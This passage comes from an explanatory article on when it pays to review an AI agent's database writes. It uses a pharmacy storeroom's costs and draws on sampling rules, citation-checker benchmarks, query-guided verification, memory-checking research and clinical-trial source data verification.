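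The choice is also less clear-cut when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the average cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review:

*R*(1 − *a*) + *H* × *a* × (1 + *βa*)

*R* is the cost of reviewing an action, *H* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how much worse that harm becomes as more of the other actions go unreviewed. If *β* is zero, people should review everything when *H* exceeds *R* and nothing otherwise, as in Deming's rule. If errors spread, the total cost can be lowest when people review only some actions and leave a share *a* = (*R* − *H*)/(2*βH*) unreviewed. In the paper's examples, people review about a fifth of actions when the harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is four fifths. If errors didn't spread, they would review none in either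 case. Using the formula requires a value for *β*, which few organisations would know.

### Learning the error rate from a sample

The cost test is reliable only if its value for *p* is accurate. Deming stresses that "inspect nothing" is not a rule for people who lack information, and advises companies to keep inspecting some incoming material even when inspecting all of it isn't worth the cost. The storeroom can do the same by comparing a random sample of entries with their delivery notes.

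The 3/*n* rule holds because, if the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent entries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 error-free entries, the storeroom can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Lonkar proves the same result for automated document reading.

Deciding whether the storeroom should use a check requires knowing only whether *p* is above or below the point where that check becomes worth its cost. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 errors in 300 entries. The best estimate of *p* is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. Throughout that range, the AI check is worth its cost and a person's review of ordinary drugs is not, even as the only check. A larger sample would give a better estimate but wouldn't change either decision.

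For controlled drugs, a sample is much less useful. A person's review is worth its cost if more than 0.04% of the entries that pass the AI check are wrong. To show that the error rate is lower, the storeroom would have to compare about 8,000 entries and find no errors, at a cost of €12,000. Few storerooms receive that many deliveries of controlled drugs, so most would have to keep reviewing every entry.

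| Check the storeroom might drop | Error rate at which it breaks even | Error-free sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary drug | 4.8% | About 60 |
| AI source check, ordinary drug | 0.26% | About 1,200 |
| Person, controlled drug | 0.04% | About 8,000 |

These samples have to be larger if errors cluster. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier, or pages from one document, may not be independent, so 1,200 entries from three suppliers give much weaker evidence than 1,200 entries from 100. Lonkar also argues against letting a good overall score hide errors in critical fields. If the agent is nearly always right about dates but often wrong about quantities, the storeroom should use the error rate for quantities to decide whether to check quantities.

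Sampling measures the error rate but does little to protect the records. Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) describes a supplier that has delivered a million parts with three defects. The next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 510 of its parts and finding them all good raises that only to 99.8%. Sampling the storeroom's entries will likewise leave most scattered errors in place, although it may reveal a common cause that staff can fix.

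### Rare errors and false alarms

As an agent improves, a larger share of a check's alarms are false, and the check can end up costing more than it saves. If the storeroom agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the AI check saves about €0.05 per write but still costs €0.07. Lowering its false alarm rate from 3% to 1% would make it worth the cost again.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations in research papers. The test contains 2,526 references, some real and some with invented or altered details. The tools wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. If about 2% of the references submitted to a conference are fabricated, the best independent tools would find one real problem for every 6 to 10 flags, and the most aggressive would find fewer than one for every 35.

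The table applies the storeroom's costs and a 2% error rate to three of the tested models. The comparison is only illustrative, since a model's performance on citations doesn't predict how well it would check delivery notes.

| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | Net gain per write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | €0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | €0.39 |
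| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | −€0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be worth more to the storeroom than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a smaller share of its flags are real errors, because each extra error it catches saves €39 and each extra false alarm costs only €2. Gemini would be the better choice if an uncaught error cost less than about €26. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches almost as many errors as Claude but would cost the storeroom more than having no check at all, so catch rate alone does not show whether a checker is worth using.

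This calculation assumes that staff have time for every alarm. In 1,000 deliveries, Claude would raise about 176 alarms and Gemini 59. If staff can handle only 60, the storeroom may do better with Gemini.

When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, its false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, although every database lacks some real papers. A checker in the storeroom could make the same mistake by rejecting a drug code because it is missing from one supplier's list.

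A two-stage check worked much better. A rule-based program settled the clear cases, and a language model examined only the uncertain ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the check caught 99% of the bad references with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, so about one flag in three would be real. But the researchers developed the program alongside the test, and they treat this result as an upper limit.

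False alarm rates can also change without warning. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the prompt changed models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. The storeroom should therefore keep measuring *f* as well as *p*.

### Checking the records that decisions depend on

Checking one entry can be worth far more than checking another that is equally likely to be wrong. Schreiber and Amsterdamer (2026), in *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors*, give the example of a database with ten records, each linking the same person to the founding of a different company. An analyst who wants to know whether this person has ever founded a company needs only one correct record.

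Suppose an analyst wants to know whether at least one of ten records is correct, and an automated check marks all ten as correct. The analyst would reach the wrong answer only if all ten marks were wrong. If each mark has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is about one in ten million. But if the check marks all ten as incorrect, a single wrong mark is enough to make the answer wrong. If one record is almost certainly correct, having an expert examine the other nine would add almost nothing to the answer, however doubtful those nine are.

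Schreiber and Amsterdamer turn this into a procedure called MESReduce. The software traces which records support each answer to a query, then calculates a maximal error score, an upper limit on the chance that errors in checking have made the answer wrong. It uses these scores to choose which records to check again, with a better model or human workers. In their case studies, this made the answers highly reliable for much less than the cost of checking everything. The software also identifies records where another check could make the answer less certain, so that it can check others first.

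The storeroom's reordering program orders more vials when the recorded balance is below 60. If the recorded balance after a delivery is 42, an error of 108 vials changes whether the program places an order, so someone should check the entry before it runs. If the balance is 900, the same error doesn't affect tonight's order. The check can wait, but it is still needed because the error stays in the balance and may affect an order next month. MESReduce therefore suits a single report better than a running total that people will use for years.

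*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to facts an agent has stored. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address from 60 days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The stored fact is the same in both cases, so the agent could not decide when to check it using a score based on the record alone.

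A check has no value unless its result could change what the agent does. If the agent would send the documents whatever the customer replied, it shouldn't ask. If an error would be so harmful that even a positive result from an unreliable check wouldn't justify going ahead, the agent should decline without running the check.

Wang and colleagues tested a system built on these principles, AMV-Guard, in a simulated environment where they had secretly changed some of the facts. Its checks cost 34% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information, and neither system let the agent take a harmful action. Checking everything cost 62% more than AMV-Guard and still let some harmful actions through. But AMV-Guard let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases, so an organisation would need another way to finish much of the work.

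### What source data verification costs

Clinical trials have poor cost data, though they should be a good source of real figures for the cost test. Published estimates of the share of a trial's cost that goes to source data verification (SDV) range from 25% to 40%. Sheetz and colleagues put on-site monitoring done mainly for SDV at up to 25% of the total, a figure they cited from an earlier survey by Funning and colleagues.

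The estimates are also hard to reconcile. In one, SDV takes up 46% of on-site monitoring time. If all on-site monitoring makes up 25% of a trial's cost, and cost is proportional to time, SDV accounts for only about 12% of the trial's cost. Some of the higher figures may include everything monitors do during a visit, such as reviewing consent forms and training staff.

Even an accurate share wouldn't show whether SDV is worth its cost, because that depends on the errors it prevents. In the trials that Sheetz and colleagues analysed, SDV led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of values, or about one correction for every 90 values compared. If each comparison cost €1 (an invented figure), each correction would cost about €90. A sponsor would pay that to correct a wrong dose or date of death, but not the time of a routine visit.

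If software makes the comparison instead, at one cent per value, finding an error among 90 values costs less than a euro, plus the cost of any false alarms.

### Checks for different kinds of write

Errors that staff can easily undo usually cost less, but the cost also depends on when the check runs. If the AI source check runs before the commit, correcting a wrong stock entry costs €1. If it runs overnight, the reordering program may already have placed an order, and correcting the entry and cancelling the order might cost €15. The check would then save €0.35 per write instead of €0.55. Holding the write until the check finishes therefore saves about €0.20 more per write, which is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. Once someone has acted on a wrong value in a way that nobody can reverse, catching the error saves nothing, because the cost of correcting it (*r*) is as large as the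 loss from missing it (*L*).

The table ranks five kinds of write by the loss from an uncaught error, using the same invented error rate, catch rates and costs as before. All five kinds should also have format and range rules, which cost almost nothing to run.

| Kind of write | Loss from an uncaught error | Can staff undo it? | Checks that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or note that few people read | €1 | Yes | Rules only, with an occasional sample |
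| Quantity of an ordinary drug | €40 | Usually, unless a new order has shipped | AI source check before the commit |
| Payment to a supplier | €500 | Often, after a delay | AI source check, and a person if they catch different errors |
| Quantity of a controlled drug | €5,000 | Only in part | AI source check, then a person |
| Patient's allergy, or deletion of a whole table | €100,000 | Not once someone has acted on it, or without a backup | AI source check, two people and a way to limit the damage |

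Whether to have a person review supplier payments is the closest decision. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors left by the AI check saves €2.40 per payment, and the review costs €1.50. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the AI check and catches only a third of those left, the saving falls to €1.00, which is less than the review costs. The storeroom could instead have a person review only payments above a certain amount.

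A check can be worth its cost even if the agent is a poor choice for the job. After both checks, 0.12% of controlled drug entries are still wrong, which costs an average of €6 per delivery. The checks and corrections bring the total to about €7.60. A pharmacist who could enter the delivery in €2 worth of time would be cheaper if their error rate was below about 0.11%.

At the same 0.12% error rate, the most serious writes carry an expected loss of €120 each. A second reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would save €60 per write, which easily justifies paying for the review. Limiting the damage can save even more. If a tested backup reduced the loss from a mistaken deletion from €100,000 to €2,000, it would save almost €118 per deletion, even if every reviewer had missed the mistake. A backup can't do the same for a wrong allergy entry, because a doctor may prescribe a drug based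 on it before anyone restores the record. A nurse could instead read the entry back to the patient, who may know that the source document is wrong.
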